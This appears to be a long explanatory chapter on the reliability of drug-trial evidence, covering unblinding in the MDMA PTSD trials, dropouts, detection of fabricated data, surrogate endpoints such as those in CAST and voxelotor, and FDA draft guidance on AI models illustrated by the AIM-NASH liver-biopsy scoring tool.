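At the FDA's request, Lykos asked patients at the end of the MAPP2 trial which treatment they thought they had received. In its briefing document for outside advisers, the FDA (2024) reported that 49 of the 52 patients on MDMA (94%) guessed correctly, and 41 of those were certain. On placebo, 33 of 44 (75%) guessed correctly. The agency called such studies "nearly impossible to blind" and thought the therapists in the room could probably tell as well.

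Lykos used independent assessors who didn't know which patients had received MDMA, which prevented them from scoring that group more leniently. But the interview still depends on what patients say about their own symptoms, and nearly all the patients on MDMA knew they had received it.

Expectation could explain much of the benefit in the MDMA trials. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which unblinded patients exaggerated the effects they reported by 0.56 standard deviations. The standard deviation in the MDMA trials was about 12 or 13 points, so a similar bias would add about 7 points. That is most of the 9-point gap in MAPP2 and a little over half of the 12-point gap in MAPP1. Seven points may be an overestimate, because the trials in the review tested other treatments and the exaggeration was greatest for invasive procedures. According to Clinical Trials Arena, Lykos maintained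 that functional unblinding was very unlikely to explain the effect. Some of the benefit is probably real, but these trials can't show how much.

The advisers voted 9 to 2 that the evidence did not establish effectiveness and 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024). The FDA rejected the application in August 2024. In its rejection letter, which became public in 2025, the agency emphasized functional unblinding less than news reports did, which often blamed it for the rejection. The FDA first objected that the safety data were unreliable, then found that Lykos had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond week 18. It discussed unblinding under its last objection, which was about who had enrolled.

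About 40% of the patients had taken MDMA before, compared with 16% to 21% of people with moderate or severe mental illness in the FDA's survey figures. Someone who knows how MDMA feels is more likely to recognise it and may have volunteered because they expected it to help. Random assignment would still have spread these people across both groups, but those on placebo would have been unusually quick to notice that they felt no effect.

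The FDA told Lykos that the most efficient way forward was a new trial that limited the number of people who had used MDMA before, measured patients' expectations beforehand, and had a longer blinded follow-up. The company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, resubmitted its application in August 2026 without a new phase 3 trial, according to HCPLive's *MDMA-Assisted Therapy NDA Resubmitted to FDA for PTSD*.

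### Remedies and their limits

An active placebo has side effects like the drug's but doesn't treat the disease. If the rash pill dries the mouth, the sponsor could give the control group something else that does. But the control has to be close to neutral, because one that makes people worse exaggerates the drug's benefit. Lykos and the FDA considered a low dose of MDMA as the control, but in earlier studies some patients on 25 or 30 milligrams became more anxious, and five people on the 25-milligram dose ended with worse PTSD scores.

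Comparing several doses can be more informative than using one control. In a phase 2 trial of the psychedelic psilocybin, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) gave patients with hard-to-treat depression 25, 10 or 1 milligrams. Depression scores fell by 12.0, 7.9 and 5.4 points, respectively. A benefit that rises with dose is some reassurance, but patients can feel the difference between a strong dose and a weak one, and the 10-milligram dose was not significantly better than the 1-milligram dose.

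Independent assessors cost relatively little. They can rate photographs or recorded interviews without meeting the patient, and image-scoring software can do some of this work. Yet unblinded trials seldom use blinded assessors, according to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*.

Asking patients to guess their treatment can help measure how well blinding worked, but it can't fix failed blinding, and the answers are easy to misread. Suppose blinding in the rash trial is perfect, and every patient whose skin clears guesses "pill" while everyone else guesses "placebo". Since 45% of the pill group and 30% of the placebo group have clear skin, 57.5% of all guesses are right, more than the 50% expected by chance, because patients have noticed the drug's benefit. It is better to ask early, before the drug could have worked, and to ask for reasons.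 Still, reasons can be ambiguous. In MAPP2, 87% of the MDMA group cited a positive mental or emotional effect, which could mean either the drug's immediate high or relief from PTSD.

A sponsor also can't remove the patients who guessed their treatment correctly and analyse the rest. If the drug works, the rest will disproportionately be drug patients it didn't help and placebo patients who recovered on their own, which biases the comparison against the drug.

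In July 2026 the FDA recommended most of these measures in its final guidance on psychedelic drugs. Patients and investigators should both complete blinding questionnaires, and results should be "strongly persuasive and robust across study endpoints" (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development*, 2026). The agency will soon have to apply this advice to psilocybin. Compass Pathways completed its application for the drug in November, citing three positive trials with more than 1,000 participants (Derman, *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, 2026).

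### Patients who leave

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if the analysis includes everyone the computer assigned. Suppose the rash pill is useless and causes nausea. The sponsor assigns 200 patients to each group, and the rash will clear by itself in 60 patients in each group. Patients whose skin is improving put up with the nausea, while 60 of those whose skin isn't improving quit the pill and stop coming to the clinic. In the placebo group, only ten such patients quit.

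If the sponsor analyses only the patients who stayed in the trial, 60 of 140 on the pill (43%) have clear skin, compared with 60 of 190 on placebo (32%). The p-value is 0.018, so a useless drug passes, even though the trial was blinded and no data were falsified.

In a real trial, nobody knows how the missing patients would have done. A sensitivity analysis tests whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about them. A common type is the tipping-point analysis, in which the assumptions get steadily worse for the drug until the result is no longer significant. In the table below, three of the ten missing placebo patients count as clear, about the same rate as among those who stayed, which brings the placebo total to 63 of 200.

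| Assumed clear among the 60 who left the pill group | Total clear on pill | Gap over placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (same rate as those who stayed on the pill) | 86 of 200 | 11.5 points | 0.009 |
| 22 | 82 of 200 | 9.5 points | 0.024 |
| 21 | 81 of 200 | 9 points | 0.030 |
| 19 (same rate as those who stayed on placebo) | 79 of 200 | 8 points | 0.047 |
| 0 (the truth in this example) | 60 of 200 | −1.5 points | 0.63 |

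The trial fails if the rash would have cleared in 21 of the 60 dropouts (35%) instead of 26 (43%). People who gave up on a pill could easily have done that much worse than those who stayed, so the result is too fragile to trust. The p-values in the table are also too small, because they treat guessed outcomes as measured ones. Statisticians usually fill in the missing outcomes many times, with random variation, and include that uncertainty in the result.

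Now suppose that the pill works and only ten patients leave each group. Among those who stay, 90 of 190 on the pill and 60 of 190 on placebo have clear skin. In the worst case for the pill, all ten missing placebo patients would have clear skin and none of the missing pill patients would. The rates would then be 45% on the pill and 35% on placebo, with a p-value of 0.021, so no assumption about the missing patients could overturn the result.

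The best remedy is to keep people in the trial and continue measuring them after they stop taking the drug. The sponsor can also decide in advance to count anyone who leaves as a failure, which would have given the right answer for the useless pill. But this rule makes the drug look better if placebo patients leave more often, perhaps because they have guessed what they are taking.

The FDA warns in its 2026 draft that a randomised, blinded trial can also be inadequate if many patients drop out and this raises major concerns about bias. The MDMA programme had this problem in its long-term follow-up. Only 62% of patients randomised in MAPP1 and 78% in MAPP2 had a usable follow-up assessment, at anywhere from six months to more than two years. Those who joined the follow-up had generally finished the original trials with milder symptoms than those who didn't. Thirteen patients from the MDMA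 groups and seven from the placebo groups had taken illicit MDMA.

The FDA's statisticians ran a tipping-point analysis in which they discarded scores recorded after a patient took MDMA, ketamine or a similar drug outside the trial. They replaced these scores with estimates, which they made progressively worse for the MDMA group only. In MAPP2, patients who had taken such drugs seemed to improve more than the others, so part of the lasting benefit may have come from those drugs. MAPP1 showed no such pattern.

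### Invented data

Statistical methods for missing data assume that the recorded data are real. The basic check for falsified data is to compare the trial database with source records, such as hospital charts, laboratory printouts and signed consent forms. The sponsor's monitors do this during the trial. FDA inspectors then visit some sites, often those that enrolled the most patients or had unusual results.

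In a trial of the antibiotic telithromycin with about 24,000 patients, one doctor in Alabama enrolled more than 400 people, about 1% of the adults in her town, and none of them withdrew. Such a perfect record was a warning sign, because real patients miss visits and move away. Investigators found that she had fabricated data, and she went to prison for fraud.

Statisticians can look for similar signs remotely. Invented data often vary too little, favour certain final digits, repeat blocks of values, or include visits dated on public holidays. They also tend to lack the correlations found in real patients' data, such as between a patient's rash at week 4 and at week 8. Comparing each site with all the others makes an unusual one easier to spot.

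These checks work much better on individual records than on published averages. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 that he found false data in 44% of those for which he had patient-level spreadsheets and in 2% of the rest. He sometimes asked for the spreadsheet because he was already suspicious, so the 44% is not an estimate of how common fraud is. Most of the trials were also far smaller than a pivotal drug trial. Even so, the gap suggests that most fabrication goes undetected when reviewers see only summary tables.

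Language models make trial data easier to forge. In 2023 Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had asked GPT-4, with its data analysis tool, to create a dataset comparing two kinds of eye surgery. It produced data on hundreds of patients, and the results favoured the operation they had named, although real trials had found similar results for both. Two biostatisticians examined the file for *Nature* and found mismatches between patients' names and sexes, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between measurements before and after surgery.

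Researchers have since improved the method for honest purposes, mainly to share realistic data without exposing patients' records. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (Barr, Quan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o produced 6,166 surgical records without being shown any examples, and the body mass index matched the height and weight in every record. When given summary statistics from a real database, it produced records that were statistically similar to the real ones on 12 of 13 measurements. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026), three language models each generated 1,000 records from summary figures for 12 variables describing patients with hip fractures. The best listed result missed the target averages by a mean of 0.027 standard deviations, while another missed by 0.164.

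Realistic correlations are harder to fake than realistic averages. But the flaws in the 2023 file are no longer very reassuring, because a current model can write a program that simulates how each patient changes over time, run the published fraud checks on the output, and correct whatever they flag. A clean spreadsheet is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it was a few years ago, and records that the suspected forger doesn't control matter more.

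### What a forger would need

Blinding protects against dishonest sites as well as biased ones. Suppose a trial tests the useless rash pill with 217 patients per group across 31 sites, and one site invents its 14 patients. If the doctor there knows the assignments and reports clear skin for all seven patients on the pill and none on placebo, the trial's false-positive rate rises from 2.5% to about 10%. A blinded doctor can't favor the pill this way, because invented recoveries are equally likely to fall in either group.

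Data fabricated by someone who doesn't know which treatment each patient received tends to hide real effects. If a tenth of the patients in each group are invented, with the same recovery rate in both groups, a true 15-point gap in recovery rates shrinks to 13.5 points. Like careless trial conduct, this makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass.

Someone trying to fake a favourable result in a blinded trial at dozens of sites would need the treatment codes, which a contractor usually holds, and the ability to alter a database that logs every change. The altered entries would also have to match hospital charts, pharmacy counts of returned pills and samples at outside laboratories. A language model can write a convincing chart, but it can't easily add matching records to the systems of dozens of hospitals.

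A practice that the sponsor imposes on every site is easier to miss. In the MDMA trials, the protocol defined an adverse event as any medical occurrence, but the sponsor, Lykos, told sites in its training materials to leave out "positive or favorable effects", which included signs of euphoria that the FDA needed to judge the risk of abuse. Comparing sites would not have revealed the problem, since they had all received the same instructions. FDA inspectors found the discrepancy by comparing the training slides and safety manual with the protocol, and the agency advised Lykos to consider hiring independent auditors to review all the records, including recordings of the treatment sessions.

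## Choosing an endpoint that reflects benefit to patients

Even when every record in a trial is genuine, the sponsor may have measured something that makes little difference to patients. A drug can lower a blood marker, shrink a tumour or steady the heartbeat without helping anyone live longer or feel better. The risk is greater when a model picked the drug for its effect on the same measure.

### Clinical and surrogate endpoints

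A clinical endpoint describes how patients feel, function or survive. Examples include clear skin in the rash trial, survival time, heart attacks and patients' own ratings of their pain. A surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol or the size of a tumour on a scan, is useful only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on a clinical endpoint.

Sponsors like surrogates because they change sooner and trials that use them often need fewer patients. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) report that after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, an aggressive type, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 for 20% to relapse or die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could therefore finish in about half the time.

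The FDA treats surrogates according to the evidence behind them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) defines a validated surrogate as one with a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure is an example, because several kinds of drugs that lower it have also prevented strokes. A sponsor can get ordinary approval for a drug based on its effect on a validated surrogate.

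If a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the sponsor can seek accelerated approval. According to the same group's *Glossary* (2016), the drug must treat a serious disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The sponsor generally has to run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals by the agency's main drug centre as of 30 June 2025. These drugs still have to meet the legal standard of substantial evidence. The sponsor must show convincingly that the drug affects the surrogate, even though nobody yet knows whether patients benefit.

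In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FDA writes that a clinical endpoint is "preferred when feasible" and calls a surrogate an "alternative approach" that needs scientific justification. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks this could signal a wider change in the agency's attitude to accelerated approval (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Under the draft, the FDA may still accept a less certain endpoint when a disease is severe or rare and has no good treatment.

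Preferring endpoints that reflect benefit to patients would be a real change in cancer medicine. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study of two decades of approvals for adult cancer drugs. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate endpoint. Unlike accelerated approval, regular approval carries no automatic duty to confirm the benefit.

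### Why correlation with the outcome is not enough

Tumour clearance can predict survival even when clearing the tumour does nothing to extend life. Suppose 200 people have a cancer, 100 with a mild form and 100 with a severe form. Whether or not their tumour clears, 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones survive for five years. A drug clears the visible tumour in 60 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones. Of the 80 patients whose tumour cleared, 64 survive (80%), compared with 76 of the other 120 (63%), because more of the patients whose tumour cleared had the mild form. A drug that cleared all 200 tumours and did nothing else would leave five-year survival at 70%, the same as with no treatment.

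To stand in for survival, a marker has to pass a harder test. Across many randomised trials, the drugs that improve the marker most must also be the ones that improve survival most. Statisticians express this as a trial-level R², which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in drugs' effects on the outcome that their effects on the marker account for. Buyse and colleagues report these figures:

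| Disease | Surrogate | Outcome it should predict | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Relapse and similar events, or death | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Relapse or death | Death | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced bowel cancer, older trials | Growth of the cancer, or death | Death | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
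| Advanced bowel cancer, newer analysis | Growth of the cancer, or death | Death | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the breast cancer trials in the top row, patients with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the rate of later events seen in other patients, so a doctor can use this result to judge a patient's outlook. But how much a drug raised the share of such patients barely predicted whether it prevented relapses. Critics reply that 12 trials of very different treatments are weak evidence for that conclusion. Doctors may also give extra treatment to patients whose cancer remains, which can hide a real difference between drugs.

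A surrogate can lose its validity. In bowel cancer, the surrogate predicted survival almost perfectly when patients had few treatment options after the trial drug, but much less well once they had more. Buyse and colleagues add that validation from older drugs may not carry over to a drug with a new mechanism. This concern applies to a drug aimed at a target that only a model has proposed.

The statistician Ross Prentice required that a surrogate marker capture the whole net effect of the treatment on the outcome. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, explain how a marker can fail to do this. The marker may be a by-product of the disease, so that changing it does not change the outcome. The disease may cause damage through several pathways, only one of which involves the marker. A drug may help through a pathway that bypasses the marker, so measuring the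 marker would miss a real benefit. Most importantly, the drug may cause harm through effects unrelated to the disease. Even a perfect marker can mislead if the drug changes it too little, or too briefly, to affect the outcome.

### CAST

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are several times as likely to die of heart trouble, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The FDA approved three drugs that suppressed the extra beats well, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for people with life-threatening or severely troublesome rhythms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths.

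The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats save lives among people who have survived a heart attack. The investigators tried the drugs on each patient first and randomised only those whose extra beats were suppressed, so every randomised patient had already responded on the surrogate endpoint. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The investigators stopped both drugs early, and moricizine, the trial's third drug, later proved harmful too.

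Nobody established how the drugs in CAST killed people. The result also applies only to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the warning to heart conditions the trial didn't cover.

### Two approvals that did not last

Voxelotor (sold as Oxbryta) is a more recent case. In sickle cell disease, faulty haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, clumps together when it releases its oxygen. The cells bend, break down early and block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain. Voxelotor keeps haemoglobin in its oxygen-carrying form, so fewer cells break down.

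The main trial of voxelotor, a sickle cell drug, enrolled 274 patients. According to *A contemporary review of the management strategies for sickle cell disease*, haemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51% of patients on the higher dose and 7% on placebo. The trial found no difference between the groups in pain attacks, the outcome patients care about, though it might have been too small to detect a modest one. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2019 and extended it to children aged 4 to 11 in 2021.

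Later trials of voxelotor went badly. One enrolled 236 children at higher risk of stroke, and eight children on voxelotor died, compared with two on placebo, according to SCDAA (2024), the US patients' association for sickle cell disease. If the drug had no effect on deaths and the groups were the same size, a split at least that bad would happen about one time in 18, so this trial alone was weak evidence that voxelotor raised the risk of death. In a trial of patients with leg ulcers, one person on voxelotor and nobody on placebo died in the first 12 weeks. Everyone then took the drug, and *Drug development for sickle cell disease* reports that eight of 88 patients died. That phase had no control group, but the number of deaths was much higher than expected. Patients on voxelotor also had more pain attacks in both trials.

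Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024 (FDA, 2024), and the European Commission made its own suspension final in December 2025. *Oxbryta*, the European Medicines Agency's summary, gives no clear explanation for the harm. One possibility is that haemoglobin that holds oxygen more tightly also delivers less of it to the body, which *Red Blood Cells Beyond Oxygen Transport* notes may offset the gain. If so, the blood test accurately showed that patients had more haemoglobin, but that haemoglobin was less effective at delivering oxygen.

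A drug can also fail to deliver the expected benefit without doing obvious harm. In June 2020 the FDA gave lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the confirmatory trial, which randomised 724 patients, median survival was 8.7 months on lurbinectedin alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. Severe side effects were less common on lurbinectedin (35% against 64%), which some patients might value, but the trial had to show longer survival and did not. The FDA withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September 2026.

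### When a model has already optimised the marker

Suppose a disease slowly scars the liver, and the cells that make the scar release a protein into the blood. Patients with more of this protein reach liver failure sooner. A company trains a model on laboratory tests of how compounds change the amount of protein these cells release, then uses it to rank 10,000 new compounds by how much it predicts they will reduce that amount.

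Of the 10,000 compounds, 50 calm the scar-forming cells. These slow the scarring and cut the protein by 10% to 40%, since calmed cells still release some. Another 50 block the machinery that cells use to export the protein, which cuts it by 10% to 80% without slowing the scarring. If the cuts are spread evenly over those ranges, about 29 of the blocking compounds lower the protein more than the best calming compound does. A model that predicted the cuts perfectly would rank those 29 first. Its top-ranked compound would not slow the scarring, whereas one picked at random from the 100 active compounds would have an even chance of doing so.

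Measuring the chosen compound again corrects for the winner's curse, but it doesn't help here because the fall in the protein is real and every new measurement confirms it.

The sponsor then runs a randomised, blinded trial with 50 patients per group and the protein level as its primary endpoint. The protein falls by 60% on the drug and 5% on placebo. If individual changes vary by about 30 percentage points, the drug would pass such a trial almost every time. The trial has usefully shown that the compound reaches the liver and acts in people as it did in a dish. But it has mostly retested the model's own objective, so it gives little evidence about whether patients benefit.

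A trial with liver failure as its endpoint would pass this useless drug only 2.5% of the time. But it would need about 1,200 patients per group to have 90% power to detect a good drug that cuts the three-year rate of liver failure from 20% on placebo to 15%. That size gives sponsors a reason to prefer measuring the protein.

A drug can improve a measurement without helping patients. Sodium fluoride makes bones denser, and people with denser bones generally have fewer fractures. In a four-year trial that Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, it raised the density of women's lower spines by about a third. Yet the women did not have significantly fewer spinal fractures than women on placebo, and they broke other bones about three times as often. Software designed to maximise bone density could well have recommended sodium fluoride.

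Chemists who test a few hundred compounds and keep the best are also optimising a measurement, but a model can search far more compounds and so is more likely to find an unexpected way to score highly. Similarly, a model that picks drug targets by how closely proteins correlate with a disease in patients' data can choose a by-product of the disease instead of a cause. How often this happens among AI-discovered drugs is unknown.

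The risk also depends on what the model optimised. Zasocitinib's designers optimised how tightly and selectively it bound TYK2, while its pivotal trials measured the disease itself, psoriasis on patients' skin. Rentosertib's case is less clear, because its trials measure FVC, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

### Sponsors who choose a flattering endpoint

Nobody in the liver example acted dishonestly. A sponsor that games its endpoint knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the endpoint makes the drug look better than it is. It might omit laboratory evidence that the compound only blocks export of the protein from its application. It might measure five markers in phase 2 and persuade the regulator to accept whichever one moved, or end the trial at week 12 because the effect fades by week 24.

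Registration and early agreement with the FDA limit this kind of choice, but they don't prevent a marker from misleading everyone. The drug is still useless if the sponsor registers the protein as its endpoint and reports the result faithfully.

The two problems can occur together. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the heart-rhythm drugs are an instance of massive sponsorship bias, in which industry money shaped what doctors believed. That may explain why so many people took the drugs. But the drugs did suppress the extra beats, so even completely honest reporting of that effect would not have revealed the deaths.

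| Safeguard | Against a marker that misleads | Against a sponsor that picks a flattering endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical endpoint | Strong, because the jamming compound would show no benefit | Partial, because the sponsor can still choose among rating scales and dates unless it registers one |
| An endpoint the model never used | Good if it reflects the disease itself, such as scarring seen in a tissue sample | Weak unless the FDA agrees to it before the trial |
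| Several endpoints for distinct aspects of health | Good, and it can reveal unexpected harm | Good if the sponsor fixes the order of testing and reports them all; otherwise it has more to choose from |
| Longer follow-up | Reveals effects that fade and harm that builds slowly | Exposes a trial timed to end before the benefit fades |

An endpoint the model never used helps only if the drug can't change it through the same shortcut. Measuring the liver protein in urine as well as blood would add nothing, since the jamming compound lowers both. For the same reason, the FDA's draft gives weight to agreement between endpoints that reflect distinct and meaningful aspects of health, such as heart attacks and strokes in a trial of a heart drug.

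A clinical endpoint can also miss harm if it covers only part of what matters. Flosequinan helped people with heart failure exercise longer, a benefit they could feel, and the FDA approved it on condition that the company complete a trial measuring deaths. Fleming and DeMets report that the risk of death was 43% higher on the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Sponsors therefore need to count deaths even when the primary endpoint is another outcome.

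### What waiting costs

If regulators require proof that a drug prevents deaths, patients can die while the sponsor collects it. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, based on patients' blood counts. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as FDA officials, point out that US deaths from the disease then fell sharply and that Swedish data show patients' life expectancy restored. If the agency had insisted on survival data, many patients would have gone without the drug for years.

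Sceptics of surrogates have also been wrong. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets warned that protease inhibitors, then new HIV drugs, lowered the amount of virus in the blood only briefly, so this marker might overstate their benefit. Combinations that included these drugs later made HIV a manageable illness, and the marker is now a validated surrogate.

The acceptable risk depends on the chance that the drug works and on how much harm it would do if it failed. Suppose a drug will either cut deaths by 20% or raise them by 10%. Selling it during the survival trial saves lives on average if the chance that it works is above one in three. If a failure would be as harmful as in CAST, where the death rate rose by about 138%, that chance has to be above about 87%.

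Relying on a surrogate endpoint was safer for imatinib than for most drugs. A single abnormal enzyme drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, imatinib blocks that enzyme, and the excess white blood cells are the disease itself. A surrogate is most likely to predict benefit to patients under these conditions. None of them holds when a model picks a target in a poorly understood disease. Prasad and Makary, who want one pivotal trial to be the norm, say the FDA may still require another when a drug affects only a surrogate.

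Accelerated approval is a compromise between these risks, and it works only if the confirmatory trial finishes promptly. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many post-approval studies are behind schedule or overdue. Patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor. In 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval (Crowell & Moring, *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”*). The FDA's wider guidance on accelerated approval was still a draft in May 2026 (Clinical Leader, 2026). A sponsor whose drug acts on an unproven target could go further and enrol most of the confirmatory trial's patients before applying, which would shorten the time other patients spend taking a drug that might not work.

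## What regulators ask about the AI model itself

A sponsor may use one AI model to design a drug and another to measure whether patients improved on it. The FDA plans to examine only the second model, because the trial will show whether the drug works. This approach is mostly sound, but a discovery model's output can also end up in the evidence submitted to the FDA.

### Which models the FDA covers

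The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A sponsor might use such a model to predict how the body will process a drug, to replace some animal tests, or to measure a trial's endpoint. The draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office work, such as writing the application, that doesn't affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study. It therefore doesn't cover the models that Insilico used to pick rentosertib's target and design its molecule, but it would cover software that measured lung scarring in a rentosertib trial.

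The guidance is not binding, and the FDA doesn't seem to have finalised it. The agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* list, which runs to 20 October 2026, includes no final version. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. A final version may have an unfamiliar title, because an executive order now has federal agencies writing "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026). Sponsors haven't waited for the final text. The FDA's main drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023 (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*).

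### The seven steps

The draft takes the sponsor through seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. The sponsor describes what the model predicts, how people will use the prediction, and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do.
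4. Write a plan for showing that the model is reliable enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or give up that use of it.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every patient stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs that choice. The consequence of a mistake is also high because it could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

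In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injected drug is. A wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium. Model risk therefore depends on how a sponsor uses the model, and a sponsor can lower it by collecting other evidence.

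Most of the work is in the fourth step. The sponsor describes the model and its training data, then tests the model on independent data, such as data from a different trial or hospital system. This guards against the data leakage that inflates the scores of binding models. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together. The FDA expects more detail and stricter performance targets for riskier models.

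Writing the plan before running the tests serves the same purpose as a trial's statistical analysis plan, but outsiders can't check it in the same way. The draft doesn't call for a public registry of these plans, and a sponsor may sometimes keep the final report on file for inspectors instead of submitting it.

### A worked case: scoring liver biopsies

One example of this kind of evidence comes from AIM-NASH, a tool made by the Boston company PathAI that scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH). In this disease, fat builds up in the liver and can lead to severe scarring. Many MASH trials judge a drug by whether the biopsies improve. A pathologist grades a slice of liver for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swelling of damaged cells, called ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring, called fibrosis (0 to 4).

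Pathologists often disagree about these grades. In one of PathAI's studies, pairs of pathologists agreed on the fibrosis grade 62% of the time and on the inflammation grade 45% of the time. These figures come from the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the fullest public account of the tool.

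Inconsistent grading makes an effective drug look less effective. Suppose fibrosis really improves in 30% of patients on a drug and 15% on placebo. With perfect grading, a trial needs about 160 patients per group for 90% power. If the graders miss 20% of the real improvements and wrongly report improvement in 15% of the other patients, the measured difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 10, and the trial needs about 460 patients per group. Halving both error rates reduces that to about 260.

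PathAI trained the tool on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists and on overall grades from ten experts. The main test used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials that had supplied no training slides. The table shows how well three ways of grading agreed with the consensus of expert panels, measured by weighted kappa. This statistic gives partial credit for near misses, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

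| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The tool clearly improved the grading of inflammation and ballooning but made no real difference for fat and fibrosis. That limits its value somewhat, because Angulo and colleagues reported in 2015 that of these four features, only fibrosis was associated with patients' long-term outcomes.

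Its bigger advantage is consistency. When technicians scanned the same slides on different days, the tool gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time. When three different sites scanned them, agreement was 85% to 91%, far above the 45% to 70% between pairs of pathologists. The algorithm is "100% repeatable", as PathAI (2025) advertises, only when it grades the same image again.

### How much the pathologist adds

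The European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved AIM-NASH as an aid to a single pathologist, who reviews each grade and accepts or rejects it. Under the FDA's method, the consequence of an error is high because bad grading could help an ineffective drug reach the market. The pathologist's review is meant to limit the model's influence.

The test results suggest that the pathologist's review does less than that. A pathologist working with the tool agreed with the experts hardly better than the tool did alone. A pathologist who differs from the tool by one grade also still signs off its score, and only a difference of two or more sends the slide to a second pathologist. In the main test, one-grade disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases and two-grade disagreements in fewer than 2%. Yet a one-stage improvement in fibrosis was one of the two main endpoints in the phase 3 trial of resmetirom,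 a MASH drug. On that endpoint the tool's score usually stands, so its influence is better rated as high.

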